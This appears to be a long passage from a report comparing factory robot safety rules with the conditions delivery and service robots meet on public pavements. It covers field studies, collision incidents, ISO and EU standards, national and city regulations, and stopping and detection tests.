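| Fit adult workers | Approach speeds, sensor test pieces and contact limits | Values for children and frail people, where data exist |
| Protective shoes | Contact limits, which leave out the feet | Covers over the wheels |
| Marked areas | The 0.3 m/s limit in operating hazard zones | Geofences, which people on the street can't see |
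| Known emergency stops | Every automatic stop, as a backup | Remote stops, or pushing the robot away |
| An employer with legal duties | All conditions about the floor and the people | The robot's operator, who doesn't control the street |
| Near-miss reports | The risk assessment, which they help to correct | Complaint lines and the operator's own data |

A manufacturer can make up for the absence of some of these conditions by changing the robot. Wheel covers, for example, can protect a sandalled foot much as safety shoes would. Training is harder to replace. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-month pilot in Pittsburgh, where the city held ten outreach events to familiarise residents with Kiwibot's delivery robots. People who still knew little about the robots made up their own stories about the robots' purpose. Outreach events teach only the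 people who attend, whereas a warehouse can refuse entry to anyone without training.

### Foreseeable misuse

ISO 12100 requires designers to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The 2010 edition defines this as use the designer did not intend but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Its examples include carelessness and reflexes, and it mentions children. Field studies show what people predictably do, so they can help settle what counts as foreseeable misuse.

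Children predictably obstruct robots. For *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?* (2015), Nomura and colleagues watched a robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 13 days and interviewed 23 children, aged five to nine, who had seriously abused it. Children repeatedly blocked its path, and some kicked or punched it. Most of those interviewed were curious about its reactions or enjoyed abusing it. Adults and older children rarely joined in.

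In a field experiment described in *Too good to be true* (2024), several people of university age stole from a small humanoid robot or touched it aggressively. The robot asked them to stop, with mixed results, and the request may have encouraged some of them. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) cites reports of people striking and destroying robots unprovoked.

How far a designer has to plan for this depends on the behaviour:

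- **Blocking** is plainly foreseeable, and usually harmless if the robot waits. It becomes dangerous if the robot tries to escape into the road.
- **Climbing** is also foreseeable when the robot is a low box with a flat lid. A scanner that monitors a plane in front of the robot can't detect a child sitting on top, so the robot might drive off. A sensor for tilt or extra weight could prevent that.
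- **Kicking** is the hardest case. ISO's exclusion of illegal misuse may cover a teenager who kicks a robot over, but in most countries a five-year-old is too young to commit a crime.

Researchers have documented people kicking robots, so a maker can hardly argue that this behavior is unpredictable. A reasonable reading is that the designer should protect other people when someone vandalizes a robot, for instance by making its wheels stop when it is on its side, but need not protect the robot itself.

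Bystanders who help a robot can also get hurt. *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) reports that students followed Kiwibot robots in San José, California, for 12 hours in 2021. During nine of those hours, the robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, and bystanders helped every time. Construction workers freed one robot that got caught in wires on a building site. Alexander worries that people might also try to help a robot on tram tracks. Factory staff, unlike these bystanders, learn when not to approach a machine.

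### Conflicts on a university campus

The most detailed count of everyday encounters comes from Northern Arizona University, where Starship had operated about 30 robots since March 2019. For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) put cameras at ten busy campus sites for five days in autumn 2021. They reviewed 187 hours of video, mostly from mealtimes and the breaks between classes, looking for cases in which a robot and a person crossed the same spot within five seconds of each other.

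Of the 192 encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, 40 were dangerous conflicts, with a gap of 1.5 seconds or less, and 66 were moderate ones, with a gap of up to three seconds. Pedestrians were involved in 38 of the dangerous conflicts.

In 12 encounters, the gap was zero. According to the full report, this meant either a crash or that part of a person's body was directly above the robot, as might happen if someone stepped over it. Northern Arizona University's *Got robot delivery?*, a summary for the public, calls all 12 collisions, but 12 is only the highest possible number of collisions among these encounters. The study didn't measure injuries.

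Judging by the site averages, the cameras probably recorded roughly 3,000 robot passes. That would mean about one dangerous conflict in every 75 passes and one gap of zero in every 250. Both rates are rough because the amount of video varied by site, and they apply only to busy periods.

Pedestrians reacted in 113 of their 169 encounters with robots, nearly always by swerving. Based on the published percentages, the robots reacted in about 60% of all encounters, mostly by stopping or slowing down. In half of the 28 dangerous conflicts in which the robot was first to reach the point where the paths crossed, the pedestrian did not react. Gehrke and colleagues suggest that these people may not have noticed the robot or may have thought it would move out of the way in time.

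Meeting a robot head-on roughly halved the odds of a more severe conflict, probably because people could see it coming. A factory can mark a truck's route so that people know where to look, but on a campus a robot can come from behind or cross from the side.

Gehrke and colleagues left out every encounter that a person started on purpose, such as blocking a robot for fun, which makes the robots look safer. They also didn't measure how often students cut across one another with gaps of under 1.5 seconds. This is surely common between classes, and without that comparison the robots look more dangerous. The people on this campus were mostly young adults who had lived with the robots for up to two and a half years. Close encounters still happened despite this experience, which is the closest thing to training that the public gets.

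### Who makes room on city streets

City pavements have a wider mix of people. The Pittsburgh pilot ran at most three robots at a time, each weighing about 15 kg, mostly on wide or quiet pavements and never in heavy rain or snow. Only nine of its roughly 1,400 trips were real deliveries. Weinberg and colleagues nevertheless saw the robots distract and obstruct pedestrians, including children and people with dogs.

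In San José, the robots often stopped and started for no obvious reason. People stopped too, looked at the robot and then walked round it or changed direction. The robots went round people much less often. Taking pictures was the most common reaction, followed by getting in the robot's way, by accident or out of curiosity. A few people repeatedly stepped in front of a robot. The observers recorded close calls but no contact with people or objects. Almost 40% of the observations came from a shopping mall, where there were families with small children, although it accounted for a quarter of the hours.

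Researchers walked beside delivery robots in crowded streets for *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) and found that people consistently had to give way and the robots rarely moved first. The robots were about knee-high and few pedestrians looked down, so many people avoided them only at the last moment. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reports that video studies of robots in public often show people clearing space for the robot and adapting to its movements. This fits the simulations described earlier, in which the planners avoided collisions only when people cooperated.

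Pedestrians can easily make room for a robot on a wide pavement, but on a narrow one they may step into the road to do so, as Tan and Guan report from Pittsburgh. This would not count as a failure under a separation rule, because the robot and the pedestrian stay apart. In principle, the rule has the same weakness in a warehouse, but planners there decide where people can step aside.

### Collisions and the conditions that were missing

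In July 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The robot was about 1.5 metres tall and weighed about 136 kg. The boy's parents said that it knocked him down and ran over his foot. Knightscope said that the robot swerved to avoid him, that he ran backwards into it, and that it then stopped. He wasn't seriously hurt. Even by the company's account, the robot was apparently still moving when they touched, so it was not passively safe. The factory standards would have offered the boy little protection. ISO 13855 does not cover children his age or people who are running, and his legs were probably thinner than the standard test pieces.

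KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports a parking attendant's claim that a Starship robot knocked her down while she was working in a university garage in autumn 2023. The woman, who is 73, also alleges that it rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up, according to *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. Another company ran the robot, so her employer may have had no say in its speed or route. If a truck did this in a warehouse, a colleague could press the emergency stop.

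Two robots drove through the glass of bus shelters in Chicago in March 2026. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) mentions a similar crash in Valence, reports no injuries and attributes the crashes to the robots' AI navigation. University of Pennsylvania's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) gives the companies' more specific explanations. Serve Robotics said that three sensors on its robot had failed at the same time. Coco said that dull light made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator then chose to steer through the shelter.

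Serve's chief executive called the triple failure unusual, because normally one sensor catches what another misses. But cameras and lasers can miss clean glass for the same reason, so their failures tend to coincide. If the failures were independent and each of three sensors missed a pane once in 1,000 times, all three would miss it once in a billion. A factory can put stickers on its glass walls, but Serve instead programmed its robots to slow down near bus shelters, which doesn't help with other glass. Coco gave more training to its operators, some of whom work far from the robots.

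In the most recent case, on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A bus driver braked hard and standing passengers fell, which injured up to nine people, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). No separation distance or contact limit applies to passengers inside a bus. Starship attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, as The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports. Warehouse trucks can get their right of way from a central computer, but this robot had to read a signal designed for people.

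The city's transport company said the robot left the scene of the accident, which may be an offence, but Starship said its data showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. A factory would have a supervisor to secure the scene and a procedure for recording the accident.

### Operators' records and disabled people's objections

Operators point to how much their robots have already done. estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* says Starship's 2,700 robots make 100,000 road crossings a day and have made about 200 million in total. Coco says its robots have completed more than a million miles of deliveries and that the Chicago crash was the first "of this kind". With this much use, many more cases would probably have come to light if the robots often injured people seriously.

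However, none of these figures comes with a count of injuries or near misses. Coco also worded its claim narrowly, since a train had destroyed one of its robots in Miami two months before the Chicago crash. If Starship's robots misread a signal once in a million crossings, it would happen every ten days. Usually no bus would be coming, and perhaps nobody would report the error.

Outside reporting is patchy. Chicago added a category for robot complaints to its city helpline in December 2025, but the helpline records complaints only from people who know about it and call. NJDOT BPRC lists inconsistent incident reporting among the gaps in current rules. The Arizona case appeared in the news almost three years after the alleged collision.

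Serve's chief executive also argues that robots make cities safer because each of their trips replaces a car trip. Cars are much heavier and faster, so robots could improve safety where they do replace car trips. Some of the people Alexander's students interviewed pointed out that robots may replace cargo bikes instead. Even if injuries fall overall, some of the risk moves from the road to the pavement, where people faced less of it before.

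Disabled people would bear much of that risk. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study with people who have mobility disabilities, notes that delivery robots face many of the same difficulties on pavements as they do, and can become obstacles themselves. A robot and a wheelchair user need the same dropped kerbs and smooth surfaces, so they are likely to meet where there is no other route.

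*Delivery Robots*, by the British walking charity Living Streets, opposes all robots on pavements. It argues that they take space from wheelchair users, visually impaired people, older people and adults with prams, and it lists incidents, including one in Los Angeles in which a robot hit a man with cerebral palsy on his mobility scooter. The list shows that such collisions happen but, like the operators' totals, gives no injury rate.

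The charity also mentions that British delivery robots usually drive at up to 4 mph, the same speed as powered mobility devices. But a mobility scooter has a driver who can talk to other people and may have no other way to get about, which weakens the argument an operator could make that pavements already cope with vehicles at this speed.

Surveys of the general public do not reliably reveal these objections. More than 80% of the 82 people surveyed in San José felt safe or very safe around the robots, but many had never seen one in person. The main safety concern in the longer interviews was that robots might block a pavement or crossing that disabled people need.

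### Sounds, lights and screens

A warehouse can teach its staff once what a truck's beeps and lights mean, but people on a street have to understand a robot's signals the first time they encounter them. The evidence that they do is mixed.

Weinberg and colleagues review earlier experiments. In one, people could not fully interpret strips of coloured lights without training. In another, people preferred screens with text and detailed graphics to lights alone. In a third, people found flashing lights easier to interpret, especially when the robot used them like a car's indicators, perhaps because they already knew what indicators mean. Arrows projected onto the ground may work better than lights on the robot, but people may need training for those too.

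Movement can be just as ambiguous. Weinberg and colleagues cite studies in which people did not always understand why a robot was backing off or moving out of the way. A robot that reverses off a kerb ramp to let a wheelchair through may need to make its intention clearer. The San José robots had screens with smiles and frowns, which didn't show people where the robot would go next. They also had flags, but some drivers and cyclists didn't notice them.

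Starship's robots chirp when they come close to someone. Gehrke and colleagues think this may be too late for cyclists, e-scooter riders and wheelchair users moving faster than walking pace. If a cyclist at 5 m/s and a robot at 1.5 m/s head towards each other, the robot has to chirp 6.5 metres away to give one second's warning. Even with one person per 20 square metres, a half-circle of that radius holds about three people on average. A robot that chirped at all of them would rarely be silent, and people would probably learn to ignore it. Gehrke and colleagues suggest sounding the warning only in selected busy areas and putting up signs there.

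These experiments mostly measured what people understood or preferred, which is weaker evidence than a fall in collisions. Signals also don't reach some of the people who most need them, since blind pedestrians can't see an arrow on the ground and deaf pedestrians can't hear a chirp. Neither signal would have helped Girma, the deafblind lawyer who was with her guide dog when she met a robot, so the robot would have had to move out of her way without relying on her to react.

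## Rules written for robots in public

In a factory, the employer provides many of the conditions that the safety rules depend on. Nobody does this on a street, so rules for robots in public must either make the robot's maker, its operator or the city responsible for those conditions, or leave them unmet. Nearly all of these rules require a robot to be able to stop, but few specify how far from a person it must begin to brake or how hard it may hit someone.

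### ISO 13482 for service robots

For driverless trucks that enter public zones, ISO 3691-4 refers makers to ISO 13482. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, which include household helpers, wearable devices and machines that carry people. Its replacement covers personal and professional service robots. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and it was still in the approval phase in June 2026. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar page from the testing company Intertek, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", but ISO does not appear to have announced publication. The details below come from the draft that ISO circulated for comment in 2024, so some may have changed.

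The reliability of safety functions is the factory guarantee that carries over best to public spaces. SGS, another testing company, counts seven safety functions in the 2014 edition, including the emergency stop, the protective stop and speed control, and says they must meet performance levels. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) keeps this approach and has a binding annex on how well safety functions must perform. Makers therefore still have to limit dangerous hardware failures per hour, as they do for warehouse robots.

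The separation rule carries over in a weaker form. The draft makes the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 binding, but a footnote tells designers to consider whether the figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". Designers can therefore no longer assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The footnote gives no other speed, so the designer of a robot that works among five-year-olds has to find one. At the running speed of 3.5 m/s that Meltebrink and colleagues give for that age, the protective separation distance of the delivery robot in the earlier examples grows from 2.6 to 4.4 metres.

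The footnote also mentions only intended users, and a toddler passing a delivery robot may not count as one. A careful maker would still consider the toddler, because the draft makes ISO 12100 binding, and that standard requires makers to consider the general public.

The 2014 edition gave little guidance on contact. ISO warned at the time that there was no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts. ISO/TS 15066 supplied some limits two years later, but for industrial work, and the 2024 draft does not list it among the documents it makes binding. The draft has its own clauses on collisions, physical contact and force control. It defines allowed contact as contact with the robot that is "permitted by the manufacturer". This suits a robot that helps someone out of a chair, because the task requires contact and the person has presumably agreed to it. On a pavement,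 the manufacturer would be permitting contact with people who have not agreed to it.

The draft also deals with several hazards that a factory handles by preparing the site or training the staff. It has clauses on sensing the travel surface, making people aware of the robot, moving a robot in an emergency and riding in lifts. A robot that can sense a kerb needs less site preparation than a truck that can't. But all these requirements fall on the manufacturer and the supplier. ISO 3691-4 has a binding annex on preparing the operating zone, whereas ISO 13482 doesn't require anyone to keep the pavement clear or level.

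ISO is planning a common standard for industrial and service robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements*. Its April 2026 working draft describes service robots as usable with people of "any age or ability", a much wider range of people than ISO 13855 covers. Any shared distance or force limit would have to suit all of these people.

### Roads, cargo carriers and trucks in public

The draft of ISO 13482 has no requirements for taking part in road traffic. Delivery robots cross roads all the time, and some of the worst incidents described earlier happened on crossings. In Tallinn, the dangerous act was entering the crossing on a red light, and no requirement in the draft covers that.

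The draft applies to robots that travel at up to 20 km/h, or about 5.6 m/s. Its exclusions matter more for pavements:

- **Cargo carriers.** The draft leaves out "autonomous driving Cargo e-Transporters", which have their own standard, IEC 63281-2-2. Many pavement delivery robots seem to fit that description, so the service-robot standard may not cover the commonest robot on the pavement.
- **Police robots.** It excludes robots for military or "public force" use. This would probably include the security robot that New York's police tried out on subway platforms in 2023, although a private guard robot in a shopping centre could still be covered.
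- **People as passengers.** ISO removed the 2014 clauses on robots that carry people. A self-driving wheelchair in an airport therefore needs rules from elsewhere.
- **Animals.** The 2014 edition, according to ISO (2014), included domestic animals and property where appropriate. The new draft is limited primarily to human safety.

A driverless truck that supplies the stalls in a shopping centre could have no standard covering the extra hazards of public zones. ISO 3691-4 covers the truck but refers to ISO 13482 for those hazards, and the draft of the new ISO 13482 excludes trucks that ISO 3691-4 covers. However, the draft does apply to a robot with several intended uses if one of them qualifies, so a truck designed for both a warehouse and a shopping centre would need to meet both standards. It is less clear whether ISO 13482 would apply to a truck designed only for the shopping centre.

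### Cleaning machines, UL 3300 and ISO 4448

Cleaning robots are another exclusion. IEC 63327, published in 2021, covers automatic floor-treatment machines for commercial use, such as supermarket scrubbers. A scrubber and a shelf-checking robot in the same store can therefore follow different standards, even though the same customer may step in front of both. In North America, makers also use UL 3300, a product safety standard for service, information, education and entertainment robots. Intertek lists it among the North American requirements that companies have to reconcile with ISO 13482.

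Unlike these standards, the ISO 4448 series on "public-area mobile robots" deals mainly with how a robot should behave among pedestrians. Issues in Science and Technology's *Make Room for Robots*, a policy essay from summer 2026, reports that the drafts include rules for standing aside and keeping a "shy distance" from people, and also cover communication with vulnerable road users and incident reporting. Standing aside would address a weakness of the separation rule, which a robot can satisfy by stopping on a kerb ramp in front of a wheelchair.

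The ISO series on public-area mobile robots is far from finished. The Urban Robotics Foundation, which started and leads the project, had aimed to complete it in 2025. *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 1* (2024) is a technical report that gives an overview of how such robots share kerbsides and paths with people, and it sets no requirements for makers to meet. ISO registered Part 3 as a new project only on 4 May 2026. It covers anticipating risks at middle distance during a trip, which might help a robot avoid entering a crossing that it can't leave. Part 7, on behaviour on footpaths, matters most to bystanders, but in late 2024 it was still a proposal, which ISO had received that May. Part 5, on robots' access to footpaths, had the same status.

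ISO 4448 would have no direct legal force in the United States. *Make Room for Robots* suggests that cities could write the standard's provisions into permits and points out that American workplace guidance already draws on ISO 10218. For now, most of the documents a city could cite are drafts.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It is binding law and applies outside factories as well as inside them. ISO drafted the new ISO 13482 with both laws in mind and added an annex for each, linking the standard's clauses to that law's requirements. If the EU lists the finished standard, makers who follow it will gain the legal presumption of conformity described earlier, but only for the requirements the standard covers.

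For autonomous mobile machinery, the Regulation offers two main ways to protect people. The machine can work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or it can carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. Only the second option is available on a public pavement. It keeps the factory's duty to detect people and extends it to domestic animals, including dogs, which the new ISO 13482 leaves out. But the Regulation gives no distance, approach speed or test piece. A maker has to take those from a standard, and the available figures are mostly for people aged 14 and over.

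The Regulation also requires that, where relevant, a supervisor be able to stop and restart an autonomous machine remotely, or move it to a safe position. A supervisor could then move a robot stuck on a tram track, as long as its motors and connection work. Factory rules largely lack this requirement because they can treat a stopped robot as safe in most cases.

If a safety function has fully or partially self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, the maker can't certify it alone, and an independent body must assess it. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space. The assessment requirement could cover a camera system that decides whether the robot stops for a child. The wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers a network that the maker trains and then freezes before sale, because that network no longer evolves in use. The distinction matters little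 to bystanders, since a frozen network can still fail to detect the same child every time.

The Regulation doesn't require independent assessment of every pavement robot. If a robot uses an ordinary safety scanner to stop, its maker may be able to assess it internally, even if the robot drives among thousands of people a day.

### American, Japanese and Korean law

American states regulate pavement robots more like small vehicles than like machines. Their laws call the robots personal delivery devices and mostly limit speed and weight. Washington State's law, as enacted in 2019, allows speeds up to 6 mph (2.7 m/s) and weights under 120 pounds (54 kg) without cargo. Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 allows up to 12 mph (5.4 m/s) in pedestrian areas, higher speeds on roads, and weights up to 550 pounds (249 kg) without cargo.

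Both states require brakes that can bring the robot to a controlled stop, but neither gives a stopping distance. A robot that takes 10 metres to stop gently from full speed could meet this requirement. Both also require at least $100,000 of liability insurance, although one serious head injury could cost far more than that. Insurance can compensate an injured person and may encourage operators to be careful, but it does not guarantee that the robot will stop.

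Japan set a lower speed limit, 6 km/h. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has let small remotely operated vehicles use pavements under largely the same rules as pedestrians. The vehicles may be no more than 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high. They need an emergency stop, and the operator must notify the prefecture's public safety commission before using them. The size limits are close to the dimensions of an electric wheelchair, which helps on narrow pavements, but they do not restrict the robot's weight.

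South Korea relies more on testing. Changes to its law on intelligent robots took effect in November 2023 and let outdoor robots use pavements once they have a safety certificate. Robots of up to 500 kg and 15 km/h can be certified, and certification covers 16 test items, including obstacle detection. Operators also need insurance. Of the four laws, South Korea's is closest to the factory practice of checking safety functions before a machine starts work, but it also allows the heaviest robots.

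### The rules compared

The table also includes Boston's conditions for trials, which the City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots* sets out as expectations for operators.

| Rule | Speed cap | Mass cap | Duty to detect people | Limit on contact | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2024 draft | 20 km/h | None | Clause on sensing objects | Clauses on contact; the maker decides what to allow | Not required |
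| EU Machinery Regulation | None | None | Yes, unless the zone is enclosed | No force figures | For self-evolving safety functions |
| Washington State | 6 mph | 120 lb, unloaded | None | None | None |
| Pennsylvania | 12 mph in pedestrian areas | 550 lb, unloaded | None | None | None |
| Japan | 6 km/h | None, but a size limit | None stated | No force figures | The operator notifies the authorities |
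| South Korea | 15 km/h | 500 kg | Part of certification | No force figure in the statute | Certification |
| Boston | About 5 mph | 150 lb, loaded | None listed | None listed | None listed |

A speed cap can replace a separation rule only if the robot can detect people far enough away at that speed. With the brakes and response time of the earlier examples, and a person walking towards the robot, the protective separation distance is 2.9 metres at Japan's cap, 4.0 at Boston's, 5.0 at Washington's, 9.0 at South Korea's and about 13 at Pennsylvania's. SICK's outdoor scanner has a protective field of up to 4 metres, which would be just long enough at Boston's cap and much too short at Pennsylvania's. A robot with stronger brakes would need less room, and operators may drive well below the legal maximum. But the American laws do not require a robot to slow down when its sensors can't cover the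 distance.

The caps also allow very different collision energies. A robot at Boston's limits has about 170 joules of kinetic energy, 17 times the European limit for lift doors. An unloaded robot at Pennsylvania's limits has about 3,600 joules, some 53 times as much as the 60 kg delivery robot at 1.5 m/s, which itself far exceeds the contact limits for a shin. Pennsylvania's cap therefore protects people from collisions only if something else makes the robot stop in time.

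### City permits, pauses and bans

Cities know their streets, so they can set conditions that a state or a standards body can't. Boston wants to begin with no more than 12 robots and add more only if the trial goes safely. The robots should run only between 5 a.m. and midnight, stay off the streets in severe weather and during parades and road races, and take extra care near schools, homes for older people and building sites. Operators must be able to lock down and remove their robots if a safety concern arises.

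These conditions partly replace a factory's site preparation. The ban on parades keeps robots out of dense crowds, the weather rule protects the brakes and sensors, and the limit of 12 robots caps how many can fail at once. But the city can't keep children away or make people walk, so the assumptions behind the factory rules can still fail, though less often. Boston also ran workshops at three library branches, where dozens of children moved around robots and suggested how they should signal and behave. Few other rule-makers seem to have consulted the people ISO 13855 leaves out, such as children.

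Los Angeles has written its own detailed rules, with speed limits, weight caps, accessible signs and a duty to share data. *Make Room for Robots* lists Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson among the cities that have banned delivery robots from pavements and bike lanes. A ban is the only rule here that gives bystanders a stronger guarantee than a factory does, but it also means losing the robots' deliveries. Stockholm has allowed its first fleet to run unaccompanied, as Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues describe in *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (2026).

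Chicago is already running a pilot programme in 14 neighbourhoods. In February 2026, an alderman in one of them said he would block further expansion. By mid-April, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the programme, and over a quarter of them had submitted incident reports, which included collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs and prams. These thousand or more reports can't give an injury rate, because people who sign a petition are not a random sample and some may have reported the same event, but they do suggest that the city's own data would be worth publishing.

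City rules mostly apply to robots one at a time, so they can miss problems that arise across a fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops, as the vehicle code requires, but nearly 1,600 stoppages followed and someone had to retrieve 64 cars in person. One emergency dispatcher waited on hold with the company for nearly an hour. Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, American experts on autonomous vehicles, have argued that robotaxi operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. *Make Room for Robots* also suggests backup capacity or minimum staffing for remote operators. The same reasoning would apply to a large fleet of delivery robots.

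### The 2026 report on robots in public

The most ambitious attempt to fill these gaps is an American collaboration between ASTM International, a standards organisation; MassRobotics, a robotics centre in Boston; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and the Urban Robotics Foundation. They held a workshop in September 2025 with people from government, industry, healthcare and city planning. They published their full report, which MassRobotics' *Reports and Studies* lists as *Robots in Public*, in 2026.

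MassRobotics' *Public-Facing Robots in Shared Spaces*, a summary of the workshop's findings, reports that most regulations treat robots as products, vehicles or pilot projects. None of these categories fits a machine that operates among people who have no training and never agreed to its presence. The participants concluded that robots should adapt to the people around them rather than expect people to adapt to them. This reverses the factory arrangement, in which trained staff step aside for a slow truck with its detection muted.

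The group recommends four measures that it considers usable now:

- registering robots and marking them so that people can identify them
- basic technical safety expectations, defined by outcomes
- standard incident reports, backed by limited "black box" data
- operating rules that vary with the place, the time and the density of people.

It also calls for emergency crews to be able to identify a robot quickly and intervene. In Miami, a visible ID and contact number on the robot might have helped someone warn the railway in time. Incident reports like those in aviation would replace the near-miss reports that a factory collects, and density rules could keep robots out of crowds too dense for them to keep their distance. An expectation defined by outcomes still needs a number, such as a maximum rate of injuries per kilometre, and the summary doesn't propose one.

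*Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026), a notice of the report in the trade publication The Robot Report, adds that governance may be a bigger barrier to growth than technology. Companies do face different rules in every city, and responsibilities are often unclear. For safety, however, the claim seems to understate the technical problems. Registering robots would not make a scanner detect a toddler lying down, and a uniform national rule could spread a bad speed limit across the country.

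### Whether robots should always yield

Most rules for pavement robots assume that the robot always gives way to people, except when crossing a road as pedestrians do. In the World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025), Bern Grush of the Urban Robotics Foundation calls this default inadequate for the range of robots that will appear in public. The article's examples include an automated wheelchair whose passenger can't steer it, a robotic guide dog, a police robot on its way to an incident and a robot carrying emergency supplies to a cardiac patient.

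The wheelchair is the most persuasive of these. Its passenger has the same claim to the pavement as anyone else, and shouldn't lose it because a computer does the steering. Much the same is true of a blind person with a robotic guide dog. Both are weak precedents for a robot that travels alone, because the priority belongs to the person.

Priority for unaccompanied robots is harder to implement. People would have to recognise that a robot is carrying medicine rather than lunch. Grush considers coloured markings, quiet sounds and phone alerts, because sirens on every street would be unbearable. Companies might exaggerate how urgent their cargo is, and rich customers might pay for priority. The article proposes trials in airports and hospital grounds first, with disability advocates helping to design and judge them.

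The Urban Robotics Foundation is also one of the four organisations behind the finding that robots must adapt to bystanders, so the two views may be less opposed than they sound. A robot could ask people to make way and still stop whenever they don't. The separation guarantee would then still hold, and priority would delay other people only a little, unless they stepped into the road to make room. The guarantee would weaken if priority allowed a robot to pass closer to people than its stopping distance permits. Grush leaves open whether a medical robot should risk passing very close to a pedestrian when a detour would critically delay it.

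If the robot has to keep its distance from people, giving it priority helps only when they make way for it. In the random crowd used earlier, with 0.5 people per square metre, the delivery robot could typically drive at about 0.38 m/s, so a 500-metre trip would take about 22 minutes. Someone walking briskly with the medicine could cover it in just over five minutes.

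## What can still be verified

A city that wants more evidence than the rules require can test the robot in a yard, for example by measuring its brakes. It can't test street conditions this way, because they depend on the place and change from hour to hour. These conditions include how many children run past a school, how often bins narrow the pavement and whether drivers expect a robot on the crossing. An operator can only sample them, by driving there and recording what happens.

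The safety measures that Belzile and colleagues list for a robot on a building site divide in the same way. A lower top speed, an automatic brake and a bumper remain with the robot when it moves to another site. The pedestrian traffic plan, daily safety meetings, lighting and full-time guard belong to the original site, so testing the robot cannot show whether the next site has them.

### Stopping tests

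To measure stopping distance, a tester drives the robot at a set speed, triggers the safety function and records how far it travels before stopping. It helps to measure response time and braking separately, because a software update may change the response time and worn tyres may affect the braking.

Load and slope have to be tested together. Suppose the brakes of the delivery robot in the earlier examples can supply at most 120 newtons, enough to slow 60 kg at 2 m/s². The table gives the robot's braking distance from 1.5 m/s at 60 kg and at 80 kg, after a shop has overloaded it.

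| Weight | Level ground | 10% downhill |
|---|---|---|
| 60 kg | 0.56 m | 1.1 m |
| 80 kg | 0.75 m | 2.1 m |

The overload alone adds about 0.2 metres to the stopping distance, and the slope alone adds about 0.5. Together they add 1.6 metres, because the slope uses up most of the braking force that the heavier load leaves. A tester who varied one condition at a time would miss the combined effect.

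Three loads, three slopes and three surfaces make 27 combinations, and ten stops for each make 270, perhaps a few days' work. The tester can skip some combinations. On ice, for example, wheel grip limits the braking force, so the load hardly matters. The results apply to the robot as tested, so the operator would have to repeat some stops as the tyres and brakes wear.

### The German trials

The most thorough attempt to adapt industrial tests to public places took place in Germany from 2023 to 2025. Memmesheimer and colleagues evaluated three commercial robots: a humanoid that recommended books in a library, a litter collector in a park and a sweeper in a pedestrian underpass. A panel agreed on the criteria at a workshop in Bonn in December 2023. It then spent a day with each robot in a controlled setting and later a day with it in public. Experts in occupational safety and product certification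 ran the safety tests, each of which had a pass mark set beforehand. The panel left out electrical safety because it couldn't test that in a day.

The library robot stood attached to its charger throughout, so it needed no collision tests.

The park robot was more demanding. It had a depth camera and a bumper, but only the bumper was part of a safety function. The experts tested the camera anyway, as if a safety function relied on it, and made new test pieces because the industrial ones represent adults:

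- **A standing five-year-old.** A cylinder 12 cm thick stands on a cone that narrows to 4.5 cm at the ground, 1 metre tall in all.
- **A squatting five-year-old.** This is a cylinder 50 cm tall and 30 cm thick.
- **A hiking pole.** The pole is 2 cm thick, and someone could fall if the robot knocked it away.
- **The leg of a charcoal grill.** This is a chrome pipe 1.1 cm thick, which even safety laser scanners have trouble detecting because it is thin and shiny.

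The experts covered every test piece except the grill leg in denim or molleton, a cloth that reflects little light. The test piece for a standing child would also be a hard test for the laser scanner described earlier. It scans 15 cm above the ground, where the test piece is about 6.9 cm thick, and is only guaranteed to detect objects of 7 cm or larger.

On an artificial lawn in Stuttgart, the camera detected the objects in most instances but missed the grill leg, so the robot could have knocked over a lit grill. "Most instances" is also too vague for a safety claim. A tester needs 59 detections in a row to show with 95% confidence that a sensor detects a test piece at least 95% of the time.

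Since the camera wasn't safety-rated, protection depended on the bumper, which works only once the robot has touched someone. The experts therefore drove the robot at 0.3 m/s, the target speed for autonomous driving, into four measuring devices with springs of different stiffness to represent different parts of the body. The force was acceptable at that speed, but it exceeded the limit when a person drove the robot faster by remote control.

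This is probably the trials' most useful finding for other operators. Companies rely on remote control when a robot is stuck or its software can't handle the situation, often while people are standing around it. A speed limit in the autonomous software doesn't protect those people if the remote operator can exceed it, so the limit has to apply in every mode, and the tester has to check each one.

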